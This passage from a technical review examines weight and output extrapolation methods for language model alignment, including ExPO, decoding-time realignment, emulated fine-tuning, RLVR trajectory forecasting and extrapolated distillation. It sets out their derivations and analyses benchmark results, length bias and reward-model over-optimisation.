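All four models improve, but by less than predicted. The fully trained model gets 44% of the predicted gain and the 40% model gets 83%. So moving along the direction still helps well past the endpoint, but the improvement is already slowing by the time the search stops.

A second-order term describes the flattening. Near the aligned checkpoint,

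ω(θ₁ + αΔ) ≈ ω(θ₁) + gα − ½cα²,

where g is the slope along Δ at θ₁ and c measures how strongly the curve bends downwards. The best value is α = g/c, and beyond twice that value the model is worse than it was before extrapolation. The real drop can be steeper than this. Zheng and colleagues found that too large an α caused a sharp fall in reward and abnormally long outputs, as models produced gibberish or failed to stop.

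Whether a small step past the aligned checkpoint θ₁ improves performance depends on the slope there, which the interpolation test doesn't measure. Suppose performance along the line is 2γ − γ². It rises from 0 at the supervised checkpoint (γ = 0) to 1 at the aligned one (γ = 1), and every interpolated model scores in between, as in the experiment. But performance peaks at γ = 1 and falls beyond it. At γ = 1.5, the straight line predicts 1.5, while the true value is 0.75.

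If preference training had fully maximised ω, the slope at θ₁ would be zero and extrapolation could only lower ω. ExPO therefore works when training stops short of that maximum. A short run has too few steps to reach it, and the KL penalty keeps even a long run from getting there, so extrapolation can resemble training with a weaker penalty. Zheng and colleagues read the gain on the fully trained model as a sign that released models may not be fully optimised. That is plausible, but it means the benefit depends on the checkpoint and has to be measured for each one.

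### Extrapolating a bias towards length

Extrapolation strengthens everything in the delta, including any undesirable behavior the model learned from preference training. Length is the best-documented example. In the preference data used for Zephyr, preferred answers average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so a model can learn to write longer answers without learning much else about quality.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models on length-biased samples of the data, in which length correlates more strongly with preference, and comparing them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The table shows rewards and answer lengths on the 1,000 prompts also used to choose α.

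| Training data | Reward | Tokens per answer | Best α | Reward with ExPO | Tokens with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps, random | 3.59 | 262 | 8.0 | 5.82 | 541 |
| 10% of steps, length-biased | 4.62 | 770 | 0.2 | 4.69 | 810 |
| 20% of steps, random | 4.37 | 294 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| 20% of steps, length-biased | 5.05 | 748 | 0.4 | 5.11 | 875 |
| 40% of steps, random | 5.30 | 407 | 0.5 | 5.80 | 594 |
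| 40% of steps, length-biased | 4.90 | 671 | None helped | – | – |

At 10% of the steps, the length-biased model starts with a much higher reward than the one trained on random data, apparently because longer answers score well up to a point. But extrapolation adds only 0.07 to its reward, compared with 2.23 for the random-data model. At 40% of the steps, even the smallest α tested, 0.1, fails to improve the length-biased model. Choosing between the two deltas by the aligned models' reward after a short run would therefore mean extrapolating the wrong one.

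The random data have a milder form of the same problem, which appears as training continues. In the early version of the paper, a model trained on 5% of the data improved from 3.13 to 4.79 at α = 25, less than the models trained on 10% or 20%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that so little data cannot give an accurate direction. With 40% of the data, even a very small α made answers much longer without a lasting improvement in reward, which they attribute to the model having started to learn length as a shortcut. The best rewards generally came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens.

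Training harder on the same data had a similar effect. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the 20% run with higher learning rates or more passes through the data, the aligned models scored better before extrapolation, but their best extrapolated versions scored worse than the one from the default settings. The extrapolated models' answers also grew longer at small values of α. The choice of optimiser is another factor that Zheng and colleagues list as affecting the result. The best checkpoint to use without extrapolation may therefore not be the best one to extrapolate, and developers will usually have chosen a released model's training settings for use without extrapolation.

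### Can the reward model be trusted to choose α?

When α is chosen by reward, no KL penalty keeps the model near text that the reward model can score accurately. The search could therefore select a model whose answers score higher without being better.

The search is only a weak form of optimisation. In the early version, Zheng and colleagues tried four to six values of α for each model, which leaves far less room to exploit errors than thousands of gradient steps. To check whether ExPO had an unfair advantage from seeing the 1,000 prompts, they also trained the original models on those prompts, including the preference labels that ExPO doesn't use. This raised rewards by at most 0.20, compared with up to 2.23 for ExPO.

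The main defence of these gains is that they also appear under other measures. The interpolation test used a second reward model, and AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and corrects for length. All four models improved after that correction, so the gains aren't only a quirk of RM-Mistral-7B or a result of longer answers.

Correcting for answer length reduces the gain considerably. At 20% of the training steps, extrapolation raises the raw win rate by 14.2 points and the length-controlled win rate by 8.4. The correction removes about half of the raw gain at 10% of the steps and nearly two thirds at 40%. This is because extrapolation makes answers longer. On random data, it roughly doubled their length at 10% and 20% of the steps, well beyond the 319-token average of the preferred answers.

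The reward model also ranks the finished models differently from the judge. All four extrapolated models have a higher reward than the fully trained DPO model, but two of them have a lower length-controlled win rate. The model extrapolated from 40% of the steps has a higher reward than the one extrapolated from the full run (6.75 vs. 6.52), but its win rate is 3.6 points lower. The simplest explanation is some over-optimisation of the reward model, although with only 805 instructions, a gap of about one point could be chance.

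GPT-4 Turbo isn't fully independent either. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in the training data, and a later version judges the results. Strengthening a delta learned from GPT-4's labels should raise a GPT-4 judge's scores whether or not people would prefer the answers. The reply shows that ExPO strengthens the preferences it was meant to strengthen, but human raters would have to confirm that the resulting answers are better.

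### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to twelve public assistants with between 1.8 and 70 billion weights, including versions of Zephyr, Starling, InternLM2 and Tulu 2. Their developers had trained them with one round of DPO, repeated rounds of DPO, or reinforcement learning. The largest improvements were 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.37 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of ten. Even the largest AlpacaEval gain for these fully trained models was well below the 8.4 points gained after a fifth of the Zephyr run.

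The best values of α ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. In the early version, seven of the twelve models did best at 0.5, the largest value tried, so the search doesn't show where their improvement would have ended.

The early version also reports results on six other benchmarks that measure other abilities. ARC tests school science, HellaSwag tests common sense, Winogrande tests whether a model interprets pronouns correctly, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions. The changes below are in percentage points.

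| Test | Average change over twelve models | Largest fall or smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| HellaSwag | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| MMLU | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Winogrande | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.0 | +0.1 | +4.7 |
| GSM8K | +1.8 | −7.7 | +15.9 |

Knowledge and common-sense scores barely change, which fits the assumption that preference training adds little new knowledge. TruthfulQA scores improve for every model, though by 0.2 points or less for three of them.

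The average gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is misleading because it comes entirely from two Zephyr models, which rose from 14.0% to 28.3% and from 11.4% to 27.3%. The other ten models lost 0.8 points on average, and one of them, a version of Llama 3 trained with repeated DPO, fell from 67.3% to 59.6%. A reward model that grades answers to general instructions may not detect such a loss, so anyone who needs a model for mathematics should include mathematics problems when searching for α. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

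### Pairs of checkpoints that don't extrapolate

ExPO works only with a particular kind of checkpoint pair. In the early version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues tried four other kinds with α from 0.1 to 0.5, and none produced a better model.

| First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | How they are related | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Supervised fine-tuning of the first gave the second | Reward falls |
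| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Different base models | Model easily collapses |
| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5-0106 | Same base, separate supervised training | No benefit |
| Gemma 7B IT | Gemma 1.1 7B IT | Same base, apparently separate RLHF | No benefit |

The first failure limits how far a chat vector that comes mostly from supervised fine-tuning can be extrapolated. Zheng et al. point out that this training imitates example answers rather than directly optimizing for human preference, so there is no particular reason to expect that amplifying the change would please people more. The vector's length is also a problem. On Zephyr's figures, extrapolating from the base model with α = 0.3 would move the weights by about 0.30, eight times the change from DPO. Cao et al. likewise found that coefficients near 1 worked best when they grafted full post-training deltas.

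For models from different bases, the straight line between the two sets of weights may pass through weights that don't produce a working model, which is the failure of linear mode connectivity described earlier. The failures with the OpenChat and Gemma pairs are less obvious, because in each pair the second model is the developer's successor to the first, though the developer didn't make it by training the first further. Zheng and colleagues suggest that performance may rise and then fall along the line between such models, so the second could be better than the first even if performance is already falling at that point. Google hasn't said whether its two Gemma models share a supervised checkpoint, so the reason for that failure remains uncertain.

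### Forecasting reinforcement learning runs

Since 2025, most work on extrapolation has concerned reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually runs longer than DPO and uses more compute per step. This work usually aims to predict where a run is heading and skip some of the steps. Because the reward comes from checking answers, there is also less danger of over-optimising a learned reward model.

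The forecasts depend on whether the weights move in a straight line during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, examined this by fitting a line to each weight's value against the training step. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if the weight's values lie exactly on the line and 0 if the line fits no better than their average. In twelve reinforcement learning runs, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, and at least 70% of the weights in each run had an R² above 0.7. The log-probabilities of individual tokens in fixed sample answers followed lines about as closely.

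The pattern persisted when they raised the learning rate tenfold, changed the optimiser or skipped the earlier supervised fine-tuning, which rules out several simple explanations. Supervised fine-tuning had a median R² of only 0.43, but it was tested on a different model with a learning rate a thousand times higher, which weakens the comparison.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise. A verifiable reward marks a whole answer as right or wrong, so a good step in a failed answer gets blamed and a bad step in a successful answer gets credit. Rare patterns cancel out and only the frequent ones accumulate. Their analysis of GRPO, which leaves out its clipping rule and KL penalty, finds that near the starting weights the update is about

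√(p / (1 − p)) · v,

where p is the share of correct answers and v is the average gradient of the log-probability of correct answers, calculated at the start. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor in front only goes from 0.5 to 2, and the direction stays fixed. The possible error grows with distance from the start, however, and the derivation assumes that the gradients of log-probabilities hardly change during training, which is already close to assuming the result.

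An experiment partly supports the noise explanation. Randomly reversing the sign of the training signal for some tokens in supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. Because 0.58 is still well below the R² of the reinforcement learning runs, noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

A high R² also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the run, because Wang and colleagues fitted each line to the whole run after it had finished. Even a quantity that wanders at random often fits a line fairly well that way. In a fairer test, they used only the weights at the start and at step 300 to extrapolate to later steps, and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy improved up to a target of about step 900, which corresponds to an α of about 2 in ExPO's notation, and then declined.

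Alternating between training and extrapolation reaches further. After m ordinary training steps, the method adds the average step from that stretch n more times, then resumes training, which corrects the direction. With 20 real steps for every 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on the AIME after 180 real steps, while standard training needed 1,100, which gives the headline 6.1-fold speed-up. To reach 40%, the better schedule alternated 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps and needed 900 real ones, a speed-up of only 1.6-fold. Most of the speed-up therefore disappears between 38% and 40%, a difference of less than one problem on the 30-problem AIME.

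With the same number of real steps, alternating raised the average score on three mathematics tests and one programming test by 1.0 to 2.1 points. The programming score hardly changed and was slightly lower at two of the four budgets.

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the models' outputs. They ran two checkpoints side by side and, for each possible next token, extended the difference between the two scores. This raised the average on the four tests to 46.7%, from 44.8% with standard training. The method avoids predicting weights but requires running both checkpoints every time the model generates text.

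### Extrapolating along one main direction

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked for a simpler structure inside the delta. The change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of patterns,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each pattern is the product of a column and a row of numbers, and the coefficients σ₁, σ₂ and so on put them in order of strength. They kept only the first pattern in each matrix, known as the rank-1 part, and enlarged it to the magnitude of the full change. Models rebuilt this way averaged 99% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. That ratio gives credit for problems the base model could already solve, but the result is still surprising, and it did not hold for supervised fine-tuning.

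Their method, AlphaRL, records the rank-1 part at early checkpoints and each checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It fits a linear relation between the two, then solves for the update that should reach the target accuracy. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B with GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and RLOO. Each figure is the mean of the six benchmark scores Cai and colleagues report, because some averages in their table don't match those scores.

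| Algorithm | 40% of training | 40% plus AlphaRL | Full training | Share of remaining gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 59% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 44% |

Cai and colleagues report that this speeds up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the performance of full training. The models had already reached 86% to 91% of that performance at 40% of training, so the last column is a better measure of what the forecast adds. With DAPO, the forecast recovers nearly all of the remaining gain. With RLOO, it recovers less than half, and on the 2024 AIME it raised accuracy only from 16.7% to 17.9%, while full training reached 27.5%. Forecasts made from 10% of training recovered 30% to 46% of the remaining gain.

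There are two reasons to be cautious about the procedure. First, it uses MATH-500 both to guide the forecast and as one of the six tests. Second, if the target is accuracy relative to the finished model, as Cai and colleagues define it elsewhere in the paper, computing it requires the finished model's score, which a team trying to skip the training wouldn't have.

They also tested whether a fully trained model gains from a larger update, as ExPO would suggest. As they scaled up the rank-1 part of the update, performance rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 of the full update's magnitude. This update differs from an ordinary delta because it uses one pattern in place of all the patterns in the full update, but the result gives no sign that these models had stopped short of their best point along that direction.

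### Do long runs stay on a line?

Later work has challenged the assumption of straight lines. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the rank-1 parts of the first ten checkpoints of a run and used them to predict the next five. On four models of different sizes, the lines predicted more than half of the parameter updates poorly. For some, R² was below −0.5, so the forecast was clearly worse than using the average of the true later values.

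This is compatible with the high R² values from Wang's team. A path can be fairly straight overall and still bend enough that its first part poorly predicts the rest. The decline in accuracy after step 900 in Wang's own experiment shows the same thing. The two teams also measured different quantities: one tracked individual weights, and the other tracked the strongest pattern in each matrix. On present evidence, the overall direction of long reinforcement learning runs is steady enough to extrapolate for a while, but not to predict most of the final weights.

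*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) still extrapolates along a straight line but changes what the line is fitted to. Its method, RELEX, stacks all the early deltas of a weight matrix, finds the single direction that best describes them, and measures how far each checkpoint has moved along it. It then fits a line to those distances and extends it to a later step. Because RELEX uses the same direction for every checkpoint, its forecast excludes noise in other directions but also misses any real change of direction later in the run.

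Chen and colleagues replace straight-line extrapolation with a small predictor that can follow a curve. They first train the model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts each matrix to a small set of patterns, because they found that the strongest pattern dominates even more under that restriction. They then train the predictor on the changes between saved checkpoints. They report using 37.5% less computing than ordinary training, with equal or better performance. That corresponds to a 1.6-fold speed-up, the same as Wang's team found for reaching 40% on the AIME.

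## How is a weight difference related to a reward read from log-probabilities?

Extrapolation changes a model's weights, while the log-probability shift uses only the outputs of the same two checkpoints. If the outputs changed linearly with the weights, extrapolating would be equivalent to training on the same reward with a weaker KL penalty. Real networks only approximate this, and grafting departs from it further.

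### Deriving the implicit reward

KL-penalised training looks for the distribution π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

over answers drawn from π itself. To find the best π, define

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

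The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the optimum. If training reached it, then π₁ = π\*, and taking logarithms gives

s(x, y) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

This is the identity behind DPO and the method of Feng and colleagues.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, to which the starting checkpoint gives probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The optimum gives them probabilities 0.649 and 0.351, so their log-probabilities change by +1.18 and −0.82. These changes differ by 2, which is the difference in reward divided by β.

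The constant log Z(x), here 0.82, cancels when we compare answers to the same prompt. But it varies between prompts, so we can't use the shift to tell whether an answer to one question earned more reward than an answer to another. We also can't determine the reward's scale, because doubling both the reward and β gives the same π₁. As Feng and colleagues point out, nobody can recover β from the two checkpoints alone.

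### When training stops before the optimum

Even if training stops early, π₁ is the exact optimum for the reward β · s(x, y). This holds for any two checkpoints, however they were trained, but that reward may differ from the one used in training.

With two answers, only the scale can be wrong. If training in the example stopped when the first answer had reached 0.4, the shifts would differ by 0.98 instead of 2, as if β had been twice as large. With three or more answers, the ranking can be wrong too. Take answers with starting probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50% and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. In a model that stores a separate score for each answer, a plain policy-gradient step changes each score in proportion to

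probability × (reward − average reward).

The average reward is 0.255, so the best answer's score rises by 0.007 units and the mediocre answer's by 0.12. The mediocre answer therefore has the larger shift early in training, because the model produces it more often, although the best answer has the largest shift at the optimum. A real network shares weights between answers, so its early errors are harder to predict.

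Training also changes the probabilities of answers that the model never produced during the run. Those answers were never scored, so the changes reflect how the network generalised. A run without a KL penalty has another problem, because its optimum puts all the probability on the top-scoring answers. A language model gives every token some probability, so it never reaches that optimum, and the change in its probabilities depends partly on when the run ended.

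### Extrapolation as a weaker KL penalty

Dividing β by a number γ changes exp(r/β) to exp(γr/β). Replacing the reward with the shift then gives the new optimum,

π_γ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · (π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^γ,

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived this result, which means that one optimally aligned model and its starting checkpoint determine the optimum for every other penalty. Values of γ below one correspond to a stronger penalty and values above one to a weaker penalty.

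To connect this with weights, we need the logits, which are the raw scores a network gives to the possible next tokens. The model exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to get probabilities. Let h₀ and h₁ be the logits of the two checkpoints, and suppose that logits change linearly along the line between them:

h(θ₀ + γΔ) = h₀ + γ(h₁ − h₀).

Exponentiating the right-hand side and rescaling gives exactly π₀ · (π₁/π₀)^γ for each next token. Under this assumption, extrapolating with coefficient α is equivalent, for each token, to keeping the same reward and lowering the penalty from β to β/(1 + α).

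Suppose only two tokens are possible and alignment raises the probability of one of them from 0.5 to 0.6. Its odds go from 1 to 1.5, so the formula multiplies the starting odds by 1.5^γ. The last column of the table shows the same shift for a stronger model that already gives the token a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4.

| γ | Equivalent penalty | Original model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
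| 0 | Infinite | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 2β | 0.551 | 0.830 |
| 1 | β | 0.600 | 0.857 |
| 2 | β/2 | 0.692 | 0.900 |
| 9 | β/9 | 0.975 | 0.994 |

ExPO used γ = 9 (α = 8) after a tenth of the DPO steps. Such a large value is risky if any token's ratio is far from one. If alignment raises a stray token from 0.1% to 0.3%, the formula gives that token 0.9% at γ = 2 and 95% at γ = 9. Large coefficients can therefore produce gibberish even if the logits are perfectly linear.

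When the logits are not linear, the error depends on both γ and the size of the delta. To second order, the true logit differs from the straight-line value by

½ γ(γ − 1) ΔᵀHΔ,

where H holds the logit's second derivatives. The factor in front of ΔᵀHΔ is 0.195 at γ = 1.3, the value ExPO chose for the fully trained Zephyr model, and 36 at γ = 9. But if a tenth of the training produces a delta a tenth as long, ΔᵀHΔ is a hundred times smaller, which brings the 36 down to 0.36. On this rough estimate, the errors in the two cases are within a factor of two of each other.

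Wang and colleagues found that token log-probabilities follow nearly straight paths during reinforcement learning, which is indirect evidence that the assumption is reasonable over a limited range. Tokens whose log-probabilities shifted more tended to follow straighter lines. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, for example, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely. However, these measurements come from the actual training path, which is only roughly straight, and provide little evidence about what happens beyond the last checkpoint.

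A weaker penalty should also do more damage to abilities that the reward ignores. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an example in which training on a judge's scores had lowered a model's accuracy at extractive question answering, where the answer must come from a given passage. The paper tested two changes to the weights: averaging the judge-trained checkpoint equally with its parent, and extrapolating from the parent past the judge-trained checkpoint. Over four benchmarks, averaging recovered 41% of the lost accuracy, while extrapolation added a further loss of 36% and lowered accuracy on all four. The recovery from averaging ranged from 21% to 66%, but would have been 50% on every benchmark if accuracy had changed linearly with the weights.

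### Single tokens and whole answers

Applying the formula to each token separately does not produce the distribution it gives for whole answers. The per-token version rescales after every prefix x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, so the probability of a complete answer is

π₀(y | x) · (π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^γ ÷ (Z₁ · Z₂ · Z₃ · …),

where each Z belongs to one prefix. If the product of the Zs were the same for every answer, it would be a harmless constant. But different answers pass through different prefixes.

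For example, suppose an answer has two tokens and the first is either A or B. Both checkpoints give A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, both also give each of the two options for the second token 0.5. After B, the starting checkpoint gives each option 0.5, but the aligned one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At γ = 2, the per-token formula leaves the probability of B at 0.5, because alignment did not change the probabilities for the first token. The whole-answer formula raises it to 0.62, because B leads to the answer that alignment favoured. The two formulas differ because the rescaling constant is 1 after A and 1.64 after B.

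The per-token version therefore strengthens each choice according to how alignment changed it, regardless of what that choice leads to. Extrapolated weights have the same limitation even when the logits are perfectly linear, because a language model produces one token at a time. The equivalence with a weaker penalty is exact for each next token but only approximate for complete answers.

### Combining outputs while generating text

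The formula also works without changing any weights. Liu and colleagues' method, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), runs both checkpoints at every step, combines their logits as h₀ + γ(h₁ − h₀), and samples the next token from the result. This takes twice the time and memory of ordinary generation, but it lets a team try many penalties without training a model for each one.

To check the approximation, the team trained models at the corresponding penalties. One test used a small summarisation model with a reward for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar length distributions. As the reward increased, the summaries got worse, because the reward measured only length.

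A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences. The aligned model had β = 0.1, and the team tried γ from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2, a large Google model, compared summaries for 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates generally agreed with those of the retrained models, even above γ = 1, and with both methods a weaker penalty than the original worked better. The two methods agreed less on how often the model gave the preferred summary in a pair a higher average log-probability per token, and this gap widened as γ grew.

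In examples from larger models, too much extrapolation made the output worse. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr 7B gave instructions at γ = 0 and advised against it at γ = 1. At γ = 10 it still objected, but ran words together and lost coherence. PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding claims. It invented material at very low γ, did the task correctly at γ = 2, and at γ = 5 copied the arguments word for word with stray text in between. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) also combines the logits of a reference model and an aligned model, and reports that win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, vary with γ.

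The formula extends to several rewards. If several models have the same starting checkpoint and penalty, Liu and colleagues show that the optimum for a weighted sum of their rewards is

log π = log π₀ + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + … − constant,

where s₁ and s₂ are the shifts of the separately aligned models. This is the output version of adding task vectors, with one shift in place of each weight difference.

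The shift can also come from a different model. Mitchell and co-authors introduced emulated fine-tuning in 2023, which adds a small model's shift to the logits of a larger model:

h′₀ + (h₁ − h₀),

where h′₀ belongs to the larger model. This gives the 0.857 in the table. Mitchell's team mainly used the method to study what models learn at different sizes and stages of training. A separate team developed the same idea as proxy tuning in 2024. Liu and colleagues describe it as competitive with standard fine-tuning on various benchmarks. It requires three models to run at every step and to share a vocabulary, but the larger one can have a different architecture.

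Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, give the general formula. If the small model trained with penalty β and the larger one uses β′, the larger model's optimum is

π′(y | x) ∝ π′₀(y | x) · (π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^(β/β′).

If the small model reached its own optimum, this is exactly what the larger model would reach by training on the original reward with penalty β′. The unknown constant log Z(x) disappears in the rescaling. Training a model towards this optimum avoids having to run all three models to generate text.

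### Why a graft gives a different result

A graft adds Δ to the target's weights, so the change in outputs depends on the target's own network. In the linear account given earlier, Δ changes a logit h by about ∇h(x; θ₀) · Δ in the source and by about ∇h(x; θ′) · Δ in the target. Emulated fine-tuning adds the source's change to the target's logit, so it agrees with grafting only where the two changes are equal.

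In the two-token example, emulated fine-tuning raises the stronger model's probability from 0.8 to 0.857. Suppose the stronger model's architecture also allows Δ to be grafted onto it. If Δ shifts its log-odds half as much as it shifts the source's, the probability rises only to 0.830. If the shift is as large as the source's but in the opposite direction, the probability falls to 0.727. The two-weight networks described earlier show such a reversal. Adding the source's output change would instead give both networks the same correction.

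Using outputs therefore avoids having to match hidden units, but the correction depends on how well the source handles the text. A small model that handles a proof poorly may give useless shifts for its later steps. With a graft, the target processes the text, so the delta can draw on things the source never learned. The chat vector for Traditional Chinese was added to a network trained on billions of Chinese tokens. In emulated fine-tuning, the shift would have come from two English-centred models processing Chinese, and it would have included any tendency of Llama 2-Chat to switch to English.

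It is unclear which approach works better in such a case, because no published study appears to compare a graft with emulated fine-tuning on the same three checkpoints. The Llama 3 base, its assistant and the Llama 3.1 base would be enough for a first test, since all three are public and use the same vocabulary.

### Comparing extrapolated weights and outputs

There is one direct comparison of combining logits and combining weights for extrapolation within a single model. Liu and colleagues tried both on the supervised and aligned checkpoints of Zephyr 7B, with γ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The two methods necessarily give the same model at γ = 0 and γ = 1. Liu and colleagues report that combining weights performed worse on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 grading the answers. They present combining weights as a usable compromise because the resulting model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

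Combining logits gave a score close to its maximum at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 1, and raising γ further brought little benefit. The result at γ = 0.5 suggested that a stronger penalty would lower the score only slightly. The team then trained a model at that penalty. It scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the supervised model's ability in mathematics. The formula predicted the effect of the stronger penalty well, but this was tested with only one model on one conversational benchmark.

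Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, compare ExPO with a method that trains the extrapolated outputs into a single model. It builds on on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities a teacher gives to each token. This training minimises the average of log π − log π₁. Adding and subtracting log π₀ shows that it is the same as maximising the average of

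(log π₁ − log π₀) − (log π − log π₀).

Ordinary distillation therefore already uses the teacher's shift as a reward, with a KL penalty coefficient of one. Yang and colleagues multiply that reward by γ, so the optimum is the same mixture that DeRa approximates. They call the method ExOPD when γ is above one.

The experiments started from Qwen3 4B with its thinking mode switched off. The team trained one teacher in mathematics and another in programming, then distilled one or both back into the starting model. For ExPO with two teachers, they averaged the teachers' weights before extrapolating. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests and three programming tests.

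| Method | Mathematics, one teacher | Programming, one teacher | Mathematics, two teachers | Programming, two teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| ExPO, α of 0.25 or 0.5 | 45.8 | 61.0 | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary distillation, γ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| ExOPD, γ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

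ExOPD did better than ExPO in three of the four comparisons, while ExPO did better at programming with two teachers. But ExOPD also trained on the model's own answers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of extrapolating outputs. It is fairer to compare each method with its version without extrapolation. With one teacher, ExPO scored 0.2 points below the teacher in both subjects, while ExOPD scored 1.5 and 1.3 points above ordinary distillation. Even after another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the mathematics teacher reached only 46.9, while ExOPD reached 48.0 in 50 steps.

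Raising γ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then favors tokens with unusually large log-ratios, some of which are large only because of bias, as with the stray token in the earlier example. Answers also grew longer as γ increased, much as they did with ExPO.

The choice of π₀ matters only when γ differs from 1, because π₀ cancels at γ = 1. With a 1.7B student and the 4B teachers, Yang and colleagues tried both the student's starting checkpoint and the teacher's as π₀. The teacher's gave better results, as the identity would suggest, because only subtracting the log-probabilities of the teacher's starting checkpoint isolates what the teacher's reinforcement learning changed.

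### When reward extrapolation fails

ExOPD did much worse in a later study. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four pairs of checkpoints with γ = 1.25 and averaged three training runs per method. The paper also introduced RIDE, which extrapolates the numbers inside the network instead of its outputs. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

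| Starting model | Before distillation | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

ExOPD finished below the teacher on every pair. Extrapolation can't be the only cause of the failures, because ordinary distillation also left three of the four students worse than before, whereas it had fully matched the teacher in Yang's experiments. Reinforcement learning had also raised Yang's mathematics teacher by about 31 points but three of Li's four teachers by only 3 to 6, leaving a weaker change to extrapolate.

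Li and colleagues blame sampling noise. ExOPD estimates each update from the one token that the student happened to choose. The variance of that estimate includes the term

(γ − 1)² · Var[log π₁ − log π₀],

which remains even when the student already matches the teacher. On the R1-Distill pair, the variance was 12.6 times as high at γ = 2 as at γ = 1. This is a plausible reason for the poor results at large γ, but it doesn't explain the drop at 1.25. A second term partly offsets the first, and Li and colleagues find the lowest variance near γ = 1.14. Because the variance is quadratic in γ, it should be about the same at 1.25 as at 1, yet accuracy was three points lower.

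RIDE's approach is closely related to combining logits. A language model multiplies its final hidden states, which are internal numbers, by a fixed matrix to get the logits. This step is linear, so extrapolating the final hidden states gives exactly the extrapolated logits, as long as both checkpoints use the same matrix. The reverse isn't true, because the matrix shrinks some directions much more than others. In Li's measurements, the 512 directions it shrinks most contained 80% of the change in hidden states but only 30% of the change in logits. RIDE trains the student to match extrapolated hidden states in every layer, so the matrix doesn't reduce the influence of those directions.

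RIDE's average beat the teacher's on all four pairs, but only by 0.3 to 1.1 points, and three of those leads were within the normal variation between training runs. A control on R1-Distill gives clearer evidence that the direction matters. Matching the teacher's hidden states without extrapolation gave 54.5%. Moving the target along the change from reinforcement learning gave 56.4%, while moving it the same distance in a random direction gave 55.0%. Li and colleagues did not test weight extrapolation, citing Yang's earlier result that ExOPD was stronger, so their study does not provide a second comparison between weights and outputs.

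## What happens when a stronger model is trained on the log-probability shift?

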